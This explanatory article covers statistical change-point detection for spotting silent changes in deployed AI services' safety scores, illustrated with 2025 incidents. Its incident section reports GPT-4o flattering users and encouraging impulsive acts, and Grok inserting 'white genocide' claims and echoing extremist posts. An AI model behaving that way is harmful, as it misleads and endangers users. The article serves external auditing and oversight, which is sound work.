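# Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Behavioural Shifts in AI Systems

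## Silent changes and how a score series could reveal them

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that looks for shifts in a series of measurements when their number and timing are unknown. It grew out of factory quality control. The British statistician E. S. Page published one of its founding methods in 1954, for detecting when a production process starts to turn out worse goods. The same problem arises when someone tests an AI system repeatedly. The scores from repeated runs of one test on one service, in time order, form an *evaluation series*. If the score is a *safety metric*, such as the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, a lasting shift may be the first outside evidence that the system's behaviour has changed.

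Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change them and do not always announce the changes. A *silent change* here is an unannounced change in a service's behaviour that the model's name does not show.

### What can change behind a fixed name

A model name refers to a system with several layers, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. The lowest layer is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A provider can train them further, replace them with those of a smaller model that imitates the original, or store them at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization). The system layer above includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), the filters that screen requests and answers, and the routing that decides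 which server handles a request. At the surface, the chatbot may differ from the API, the channel through which other programs reach the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) adds changes to the infrastructure that runs the model, including the type of graphics processor, the version of its software and compiler optimisations.

A refusal rate can therefore change while the weights stay the same. *The name is not the model* describes one model name reached through two serving routes. On one route, the model justified about one in ten refusals by citing a numbered "strict refusal" rule that was not in its logged system prompt, but on the other it never did. Callers could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had supplied it.

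Some interventions affect only certain requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card described safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. According to Willison (2026), who quoted the card, these included prompt modification, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and small added sets of weights, none of them visible to the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and decided to make them visible after criticism. This was not a silent change in the sense used here, because Anthropic had published the plan, but neither a single answer nor a test made of ordinary questions would have revealed it.

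*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider serving the same model differently and returning a different model under the same name, which can look alike from outside. The second is often documented policy. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months of the model behind DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat", which stayed available throughout. Names that include a date are safer. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found that dated names resolved stably while undated ones did not, and it recommends logging the model name returned with every answer. That name is still only the provider's claim, though, and it may stay the same when the provider introduces a new system prompt or filter.

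### Three incidents from 2025

In early August 2025, users of Claude began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to faults in the serving infrastructure. The first, on August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more followed on August 25 and 26. One inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word fragment. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic deployed a routing fix on September 4 and finished extending it across its own platforms on September 16.

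Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, its engineers made spot checks, and it released new versions to a small group of users first. But the evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic did not continuously test quality on its public systems. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

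Dilution must also have hidden much of the degradation. If a fault lowers the score by d points on a share s of requests, the average falls by s × d. A fault that lowered scores by ten points on the requests it affected would have lowered the Sonnet 4 average by 0.08 points in early August and by 1.6 points at the worst hour. Outside testers could have measured anything from no drop to nearly the full ten points, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server once tended to be sent there again.

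Something similar happened again in spring 2026 in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, including a line that staff added to the system prompt on April 16 to make answers shorter, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they ran a broader set and removed prompt lines one at a time. They took the line out on April 20. The API was unaffected, so a score series recorded there would have stayed flat.

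Elon Musk's company xAI blamed the Grok incidents on unapproved edits to the chatbot's system prompt, not on faulty hardware. On May 14, 2025, Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. An xAI employee had changed the prompt to dictate a response on a political topic, Newsday (2025) reported. The employee had bypassed xAI's code review for prompt changes, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts that xAI had also blamed an unapproved prompt edit for another episode that February, and that it now promised a team to watch around the clock for problems its automated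 systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok was echoing extremist posts. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot had added a set of old instructions to its prompt, including one not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later. Its statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes testing each new language model, first alone and then connected to the bot, but this time the language model had not changed. xAI did not explain whether anyone had run the tests on the upstream code, so either the tests missed the fault or they were not run because they were tied to new models rather than code updates.

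Reading xAI's published prompts would not have helped either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that he could not find the offending sentence in the public record of Grok's prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. xAI was unusual in publishing its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found no such openness for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

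The third case began with training changes to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the training signal that held such behaviour in check. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update, which it expected to be subtle. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

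Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, checked it for safety, had experts talk to it and tried it on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the scores were good and the trial users liked it. No statistical method could have detected the shift in those scores, because none of them tracked sycophancy. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* makes the related point that tests built from handcrafted prompts, or from prompts chosen because they provoke known failures, may miss misbehaviour that is new to the candidate model.

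### What outsiders can check on paper

Outsiders would have less need of a score series if they could link a published safety evaluation to the system they are using. A 2026 audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, checked whether the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies) made this possible. What the audit calls a full chain of custody requires a named version that the developer evaluated, an API identifier for the version being served, and a clear account of which changes prompt a new evaluation. No provider supplied all three. The auditors also tested some services directly, in one case by repeating deterministic requests over 30 days. They found that behaviour could vary with time, language and host, but they could not cleanly attribute the variation to any particular cause.

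Abraham and Bucknall reach a similar result with a longer questionnaire, which one rater scored and a co-author then audited. Seven of their nine developers publish quantitative safety results, but none lets an outsider match an API response to the evaluation that applies to it. Only two publish a table showing which dated version an undated name currently points to, and only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Six have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking outright or contain clauses on competing products that might be read that way, which matters to anyone planning to test a service daily for a year. Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files themselves, so an evaluator can later confirm that the same files are in use.

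### From two dates to a series

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, provided the best-known early evidence that a commercial model's behaviour had changed. The study put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of sensitive questions the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Two measurements can show that behaviour differs but not when it changed. A single abrupt change would produce the same two scores as several small changes or a gradual decline, and a fault that appeared and was fixed between the tests would not affect either score. OpenAI had dated these two versions, but a silent change has no published date, and finding when it happened takes scores from many times in between. Researchers have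 since detected changes in commercial services by testing far more often.

The basic model for such a series is short. Write X_t for the score on the t-th test, with t running from 1 to T. Then

X_t = f_t + Z_t,

where f_t is the true level at that time and Z_t is noise that averages out to zero. The level stays constant for a while, jumps, and stays constant again. Each jump is a *change point*, and the stretch between two neighbouring change points is a *segment*. If N is the number of change points, there are N + 1 segments; the analyst knows neither N nor where the jumps lie nor how high the levels are, and has to work out all of it from the scores.

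Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful requests a day to a service that refuses 95% of them up to day 60 and 92% from day 61. Here N is 1, and f_t drops from 0.95 to 0.92. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of a day's score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about one percentage point. A single day at 93.5% is therefore weak evidence of a change, but two weeks around 92% would be strong evidence. Real noise makes changes harder to detect because errors in neighbouring scores often go in the same direction.

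Constant levels are a reasonable first approximation because companies currently update their models in separate steps, and the weights do not learn from conversations (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). A system that learned continuously from its users would drift instead of jumping. The incidents of 2025 fit fairly well. Grok's July failure was a jump, then a jump back 16 hours later. The Claude routing fault was a barely perceptible step on August 5, followed by a much larger rise from August 29. That rise took a couple of days, so a step describes it only roughly.

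How often to test matters as much as what to test. Many safety checks yield one score per release. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes a careful version that compares the old and new models on the same frozen set of safety questions before approving an update, since an update can raise the average score and still bring back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. This kind of check only works if somebody knows there is a release. The July change to Grok came with no new model, so only repeated testing between releases could have caught it. Even then, one test at a random moment each week would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within the 16 hours the change was live, and one at a random moment each day would have had a two in three chance.

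An analyst can search the series in two settings. In *offline detection*, the analyst searches a finished record for changes, using the scores on both sides of every candidate date. An auditor reconstructing what happened to Claude in August 2025 would work this way. In *online detection*, the analyst decides after each new score whether to raise an alarm, using only the scores so far. Online users accept weaker evidence because they want to act while the problem lasts, so they also want a short *detection delay*, the time from the change to the alarm.

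Either search can report a change that did not occur, which is a *false alarm*, or miss one that did. *Power* is the probability of finding a change that did occur, and it rises with the size of the change and the number of scores on each side of it. Chauvin and colleagues treat the comparison of a service at two times as a test with these two possible errors and try to minimize the sum of their probabilities. Searching a whole series is harder because every date is a candidate. Someone who tested each day of an unchanging year separately, with a 5% risk of false alarm each time, should expect about 18 false alarms. A stricter threshold removes most of them but lowers power.

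A method can also correctly detect that the level fell but date the fall several days too early or too late, especially when the shift is small relative to the noise. This error matters most to engineers, who look for a cause by checking what they deployed that day. Anthropic made changes on August 25, 26 and 29, 2025, and did not at first connect the jump in complaints on the 29th with that day's load balancing change. An estimate that could be off by as much as four days might have pointed to any of the three changes.

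## Noise, correlation and cycles in evaluation scores

Two runs of the same test on an unchanged service rarely give identical scores. A change-point method has to compare every apparent shift with this variation, so the analyst needs to know how large the variation is and whether one day's error tends to carry over into the next.

### Random answers and fixed prompts

A language model writes by drawing each word fragment, or token, at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it may refuse a request on Monday and comply on Tuesday. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model refuses each of n requests independently with probability p, the measured refusal rate has a standard error of

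SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

This is the binomial standard error. It gives the earlier figure of one percentage point for 500 requests at a 95% refusal rate, and it gives 2.2 points at a 50% rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this variance into a part that comes from which questions happen to be in the test and a part that comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. A tester who reuses the same prompts in every run removes the data noise from comparisons over time, because a hard prompt is equally hard in every run. If p_i is the probability that the model refuses prompt i, the standard deviation between runs is

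√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / n,

which is never larger than the binomial figure and may be much smaller. Suppose a service always refuses 450 of 500 prompts and refuses each of the other 50 half the time. Its average refusal rate is 95%, for which the binomial formula gives 0.97 points, but the runs vary by only 0.71. If it always refused 475 prompts and never refused the other 25, every run would score exactly 95%.

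Real refusals lie between these extremes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Instability varied by subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Asking each prompt K times divides the variance between runs by K. This is safer than reducing noise by dropping borderline prompts, because a slightly looser refusal policy would probably show up first on those prompts.

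A result from a fixed set of prompts applies directly only to that set. Wang points out that repeated runs on the same questions, however many, cannot measure data noise. If the refusal rate on 500 fixed prompts falls by three points and stays there, the service now treats those prompts differently. The size of the fall across harmful requests in general is less certain, because another 500 prompts might have given a different figure. Closely related prompts increase that uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Fifty harmful requests, each paraphrased ten ways, may therefore provide little more information than the original fifty.

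### Rounding, batches and hardware

Models on shared servers usually give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they always pick the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size, which changes with traffic. The company asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of addition independent of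 batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but someone testing a commercial service from outside cannot make that change.

The labels for Larsen's models still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature zero, partly because the grader was inconsistent. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

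Hardware can affect scores more than batching does. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three of the 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less, it fell to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500.

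Batch sizes change from moment to moment, so their effect on scores resembles extra sampling noise. A move to different processors could shift a score for weeks. An auditor who detects such a shift has found a real change in the service, though perhaps not a change in safety policy.

Agents work through a task in many steps, so a small early difference between runs has more room to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the SWE-bench Verified coding problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

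### Do scores follow the clock?

Server load rises and falls with the working day. For hosted open models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found the fewest requests between 6 and 8 a.m., the most between 3 and 4 p.m., and a second plateau in the evening. If providers save computing power at busy times in ways that lower quality, such as sending some requests to a compressed model, scores could also vary over the day. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but Anthropic had not measured the effect.

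Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly cycles in the version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. They used one multiple-choice task from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs. Every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, a program requested ten solutions with the same prompt at temperature 1. The model earned a quarter of a point for each of the four options that it correctly selected or correctly left out. The only interruption lasted one day, and the program collected 6,930 answers, with a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. A regression that allowed for correlated errors found no long-term drift.

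Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and split the resulting series into sine waves of different frequencies. To set a significance threshold, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and recorded how strong each frequency became by chance. Six frequencies exceeded the threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. There was no peak at 24 hours. They attribute this to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, because multiplying a daily cycle by a weekly one produces waves with periods of 21 and 28 hours. The results match the 21-hour prediction well but the 28-hour prediction less closely. Together, the six components explained 20.3% of the variance of the averages, with a peak-to-trough swing of 0.139.

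The standard error of a ten-answer average is 0.26/√10, or about 0.08. The full swing is only 1.7 times this error, so detecting it takes a long series.

Even then, the published numbers are weak evidence for a cycle. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies separately, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, so about four should pass by chance in a series with no cycle. Six passed, and the study treats the two with the longest periods, which are adjacent, as one broad peak. If the answers were independent, averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The study's figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves little room for a cycle that makes up a fifth of it. That share, reported as 20.3%, also includes any random variation at the six frequencies. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data, so someone could repeat the analysis with a threshold that accounts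 for the number of frequencies tested.

Even if the cycle is real, the study tested only one model on one task, so it is unclear how common such cycles are. In a test of 500 prompts, scores on different questions might rise and fall together, or their fluctuations might largely cancel out. The study also did not include a model on a private server, which would have helped show whether load caused the cycle. In a shorter experiment, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 over five days that included a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average performance stayed fairly stable. Five days are too few to rule out a modest cycle.

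Guarding against daily and weekly cycles takes little effort. Spreading tests evenly over complete weeks averages out both. Testing at the same hour every day removes most of a daily cycle, but later changing the hour can create a step in the series. The current date in a system prompt can also affect scores. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that it changed benchmark performance, even on questions whose answers do not depend on the date.

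### Errors that carry over

The formulas above treat errors on different days as unrelated. Traffic, hardware and routing can stay much the same for several days, however, and then neighbouring scores tend to err in the same direction. This is *serial correlation*. Statisticians measure it with the autocovariance γ(k), the covariance between errors k steps apart; γ(0) is the ordinary variance of one score. Squaring a sum of n errors produces a term for every pair of days, so the average of n scores has variance

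(1/n) × [γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γ(k)], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

For long stretches this is close to the *long-run variance* divided by n, where the long-run variance is

σ²_LR = γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + …

In the simplest model of correlated noise, each error keeps a fraction φ of the previous one and adds a fresh random part: Z_t = φZ_{t−1} + ε_t. Then γ(k) = φ^k γ(0), and the sum is a geometric series:

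σ²_LR = γ(0) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so long averages have three times the variance they would have if the errors were independent. An analyst who assumes independence will therefore see changes that did not happen. The table shows how often this occurs when the analyst compares two long averages and aims for a false alarm rate of 5%.

| φ | Variance of long averages, relative to independent errors | Actual false alarm rate |
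|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% |

Autocorrelation increases the standard error of a short average slightly less, in proportion, than that of a long one. If a daily refusal rate has a standard deviation of one point, a 14-day average has a standard error of 0.27 points with independent errors and 0.44 points with autocorrelated errors (φ = 0.5), which is about as precise as an average of five independent scores.

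A larger test does not solve the problem. Each run samples its answers independently, so any correlation between days comes from conditions that persist. Suppose these conditions add an error of half a point to a sampling error of one point. The correlation between neighbouring days can then be at most 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. With four times as many answers per day, the sampling error falls to half a point and the limit rises to 0.5. The scores become more precise, but by less than the binomial formula implies. In the GPT-4o series, ten-answer averages varied about as much as sampling alone would make them, so there was probably little serial correlation. Scores from a daily test with thousands of answers might be more strongly correlated.

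Estimating the long-run variance is difficult because an undetected change also makes neighbouring scores similar, so methods that correct for correlation have to distinguish correlation from a change.

### When the test itself changes

A stricter threshold does not protect against a change in the measuring instrument. If a tester switches to a harsher grader, the series really does shift, and a good method will detect that with high confidence. Many safety metrics are vulnerable to this because they rely on an AI grader, a second language model that classifies each answer as harmful or not.

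Even a grader that never changes can hide changes in the service. If it passes a share a of harmful answers as safe and flags a share b of safe answers as harmful, a true harmful rate of p is measured as p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. Any change in p is therefore multiplied by 1 − a − b. The graders behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards, had error rates of 16.4% and 37.9%. At those rates, a ten-point rise in harmful answers would appear as a rise of 4.6 points.

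Editing the grader's instructions can move a score much further than sampling noise does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a grading prompt with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each one to the same saved answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright requests produced most of the disagreement.

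Scores also depend on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a grader rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

A new version of the grader may apply a different standard even when the prompt stays the same. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review the same conference submissions. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, the share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly chosen papers. Repeating the reviews with the same version changed the verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 are several releases apart, but Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also found differences between neighbouring releases. Qwen 3.6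 graded research proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals.

Not every upgrade does this. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighbouring releases of the MiniMax model on tasks with human verdicts and found that their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points. Graders with equal accuracy can still give different average scores, since one may err towards leniency and another towards harshness. These three version comparisons did not use safety metrics, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to them.

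The harness, the software that runs the test, can also affect scores. When Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model under different limits on memory and processing power, the success rate was 6 points higher without limits than with strict ones. Scores can also change when some problems are not run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model could solve 350 of the 500 problems but none of the 23 omitted ones, the omission would raise its score from 70% to 73.4%.

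A tester who has kept the raw answers can separate a grader change from a change in the service by regrading the old answers with the new grader. Suppose attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time under the old grader and 6.5% after a switch, and regrading the old answers with the new grader gives a rate of 6.2%. Then 2.2 points of the rise came from the grader and 0.3 from the service. For a long series, the tester should regrade the whole archive with one grader before searching for changes. Converting old scores to new ones with a formula takes less work, but Zhang and Yang found that it could correct a shift in the average but almost none of the disagreement about individual items.

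This works when the tester knows that the grader has changed. But a grader reached through a commercial API can change without notice, as the service under test can. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and having the current grader rescore some of them at regular intervals. The service cannot affect these saved answers, so a lasting shift in their scores points to the grader. When Li switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the service. The rescoring has to be frequent, or the changed grader may set off an alarm about the service before there are enough new scores on the saved answers to identify the cause.

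Regrading cannot undo a harness change that altered the answers themselves, such as a shorter time limit. To detect such a change, the tester can run a fixed reference model through the same test on the same days, ideally an open model with unchanged files on the tester's own hardware. If both series of scores shift together, the test is the likely cause. The MLCommons benchmark likewise grades systems against a fixed reference, to offset some of the error that its graders make on all systems.

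However, the reference has to give answers similar in kind to the service's. Zhang's rewordings moved DeepSeek V3 by up to 24.2 points and GPT-4.1 by 2.1, so a tester using GPT-4.1 as the reference for DeepSeek could have mistaken most of the effect of a grader change for a change in the service. Subtracting the reference score from every result also adds the reference's noise, which raises the standard error by about 40% if the two series are equally noisy and independent. It is often better to leave the service's scores unadjusted and check the reference at the dates where the service appears to shift.

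## Locating changes by comparing averages

To check whether a service changed on a particular date, an analyst can compare the average score before that date with the average after it and ask whether noise alone would produce so large a difference. When the date is unknown, the analyst has to repeat this for every possible date. Averages over many days are more reliable than averages over a few, so the differences must be put on a common scale to be compared across dates.

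### The contrast

Take any run of consecutive scores, from day l + 1 to day r, and split it after day k. The *contrast* is

C(l, k, r) = √[(k − l)(r − k) / (r − l)] × (average of days l + 1 to k − average of days k + 1 to r).

Statisticians usually call this comparison of the averages before and after a split the CUSUM statistic, a name it shares with the running total that Page devised for live monitoring. The comparison gives positive weights to observations before the split and negative weights to those after it, so the weights form the same step shape as a Haar wavelet.

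The difference between the averages is the apparent shift, and the square root adjusts it for the amount of data. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the left average has variance σ²/(k − l) and the right average has variance σ²/(r − k). The variance of their difference is the sum of the two:

σ² [1/(k − l) + 1/(r − k)] = σ² (r − l) / [(k − l)(r − k)].

Multiplying the difference by the square root leaves a variance of σ². In a series with no change, the contrast then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, wherever the split falls and however long the run is. Without the adjustment, the largest differences would nearly always appear near the ends, where one of the averages covers only a day or two. Contrasts below are in units of σ, so a value of 1 is unremarkable and a value of 5 is very unlikely to be noise.

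The split with the largest contrast, ignoring its sign, is the estimated date of the change. To see why, suppose that the level shifts once, by Δ, after day τ. An analyst who splits too early, at some k before τ, mixes days from the old level into the right-hand average. The expected difference shrinks from Δ to Δ(r − τ)/(r − k), and the expected contrast is

Δ (r − τ) √[(k − l) / ((r − l)(r − k))].

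The expected contrast rises steadily as k approaches τ and peaks at the true date, because splitting too early dilutes the right-hand average and splitting too late dilutes the left-hand one. The largest contrast also marks the step that fits the scores best, since the squared contrast equals the reduction in squared error from fitting two levels instead of one, as Kovács, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Seeded Binary Segmentation*. With normally distributed noise, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the date, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) derive the contrast from maximum likelihood in *Detecting A Single Change-point*.

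At the true date, with a scores before the change and b after it, the square of the expected contrast in units of σ is

(Δ²/σ²) × ab/(a + b).

The fraction ab/(a + b) is at most the smaller of a and b and at least half of it, so whether a change is detectable depends mainly on the squared size of the shift, multiplied by the length of the shorter segment beside it and divided by the noise variance. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many scores. Extra history has a limited benefit. If a service changed two weeks ago, comparing the scores since then with years of earlier scores gives at most twice the squared contrast of comparing them with only the two weeks before the change.

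A series of T scores has T − 1 possible splits, so the threshold must allow for the largest of T − 1 noisy values. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give a threshold of √(2 log T), using natural logarithms, which is 3.1 for 120 scores. The false alarm risks of the 119 splits then add up to 23%, but the overall risk is lower because neighbouring splits share almost all their data. False alarms tend to fall near the two ends of the series, where the contrasts are less closely related and so provide more separate chances of an extreme value. An analyst who assumes that every segment lasts at least a week, for example, can ignore splits near the ends and use a lower threshold.

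### Binary segmentation and the temporary dip

Binary segmentation is the simplest way to extend this test to several changes. It has four steps:

1. Compute the contrast at every split of the whole series and find the largest.
2. If it is below the threshold, stop and report no change.
3. Otherwise, record its date as a change point and cut the series there.
4. Repeat the search on each piece until no piece has a contrast above the threshold.

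The procedure is easy to program and fast. With running totals of the scores, any average takes one subtraction and one division, so a single pass computes every contrast in a piece.

A tester sends a service 200 harmful prompts a day for 120 days. The service normally refuses 90% of them, so the daily refusal rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.12 percentage points. A fall to 87% is a shift of 3/2.12, or 1.41 standard deviations. If the rate fell after day 80 and stayed down, the expected contrast at that date would be √(80 × 40/120) × 1.41, or 7.3, and binary segmentation would almost certainly find the change.

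Now suppose that the rate falls to 87% only on days 81 to 95 and then recovers. Days 81 to 120 contain 15 bad days and 25 normal ones, so their expected average is 88.9%. The apparent shift at day 80 shrinks to 1.1 points, or 0.53 standard deviations, and the expected contrast falls to 5.16 × 0.53 = 2.7. No other split has a higher expected contrast, and at day 95, when the service recovers, the expected contrast is only 1.0. Since 2.7 is below the threshold of 3.1, the procedure would typically stop at step 2 and report no change over the 120 days.

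The same scores contain strong evidence of the dip. If the analyst examines only days 1 to 95, the expected contrast at day 80 is √(80 × 15/95) × 1.41, or 5.0. This exceeds both 3.1 and a stricter threshold of 4.0 that is common when an analyst searches many parts of a series.

All these figures are expected values, and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The contrast at day 80 has a 36% chance of exceeding 3.1 in the full series and an 84% chance of exceeding 4.0 on days 1 to 95. Binary segmentation would therefore sometimes find the start of the dip by chance. Finding the end would then be easy, because the expected contrast at day 95 is 4.3 on days 81 to 120 alone. The method is weakest at its first step, which compares averages over the whole record.

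This problem is usually called *masking*, as in *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation* (2021). It is worst when shifts in opposite directions cancel out. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (Fryzlewicz, 2014) gives an example of 300 scores with changes at 130, 150 and 170. The contrast over the full series peaks near 100 and misses all three changes, while the contrast over scores 101 to 200 clearly locates the middle one. Without noise, the contrast always has a peak at a true change point, a result that *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) restates. But cancellation makes the true peaks so low that noise can produce a higher one elsewhere.

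Fryzlewicz also proves that, for binary segmentation to work reliably on shifts of a fixed size, the shortest segment between changes must grow faster than T^(3/4), where T is the length of the series. A series 16 times as long would need segments more than eight times as long. Binary segmentation therefore suits a service with a few lasting updates, but not one where faults appear and disappear within days.

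### Searching shorter stretches

The remedy is to also compute the contrast on shorter stretches of the series, some of which may contain only one change with plenty of scores on each side. In the 120-day example, the best such stretch is days 1 to 95, but the analyst does not know this in advance. The methods below differ mainly in which stretches they try.

| Method | Stretches searched | Growth of computing cost with T | Largest expected contrast for the dip |
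|---|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | The whole series, then each piece | Usually T log T, at worst T² | 2.7 |
| Wild binary segmentation | M random stretches | M × T | Up to 5.0 |
| WBS2 | About 100 new random stretches in each piece | At worst T² | Up to 5.0 |
| Seeded intervals | A fixed grid of overlapping stretches | T log T | 4.1 |
| Moving sums, 15 days on each side | Every 30-day stretch | T | 3.9 |
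| Exhaustive search | Every stretch | T³ | 5.0 |

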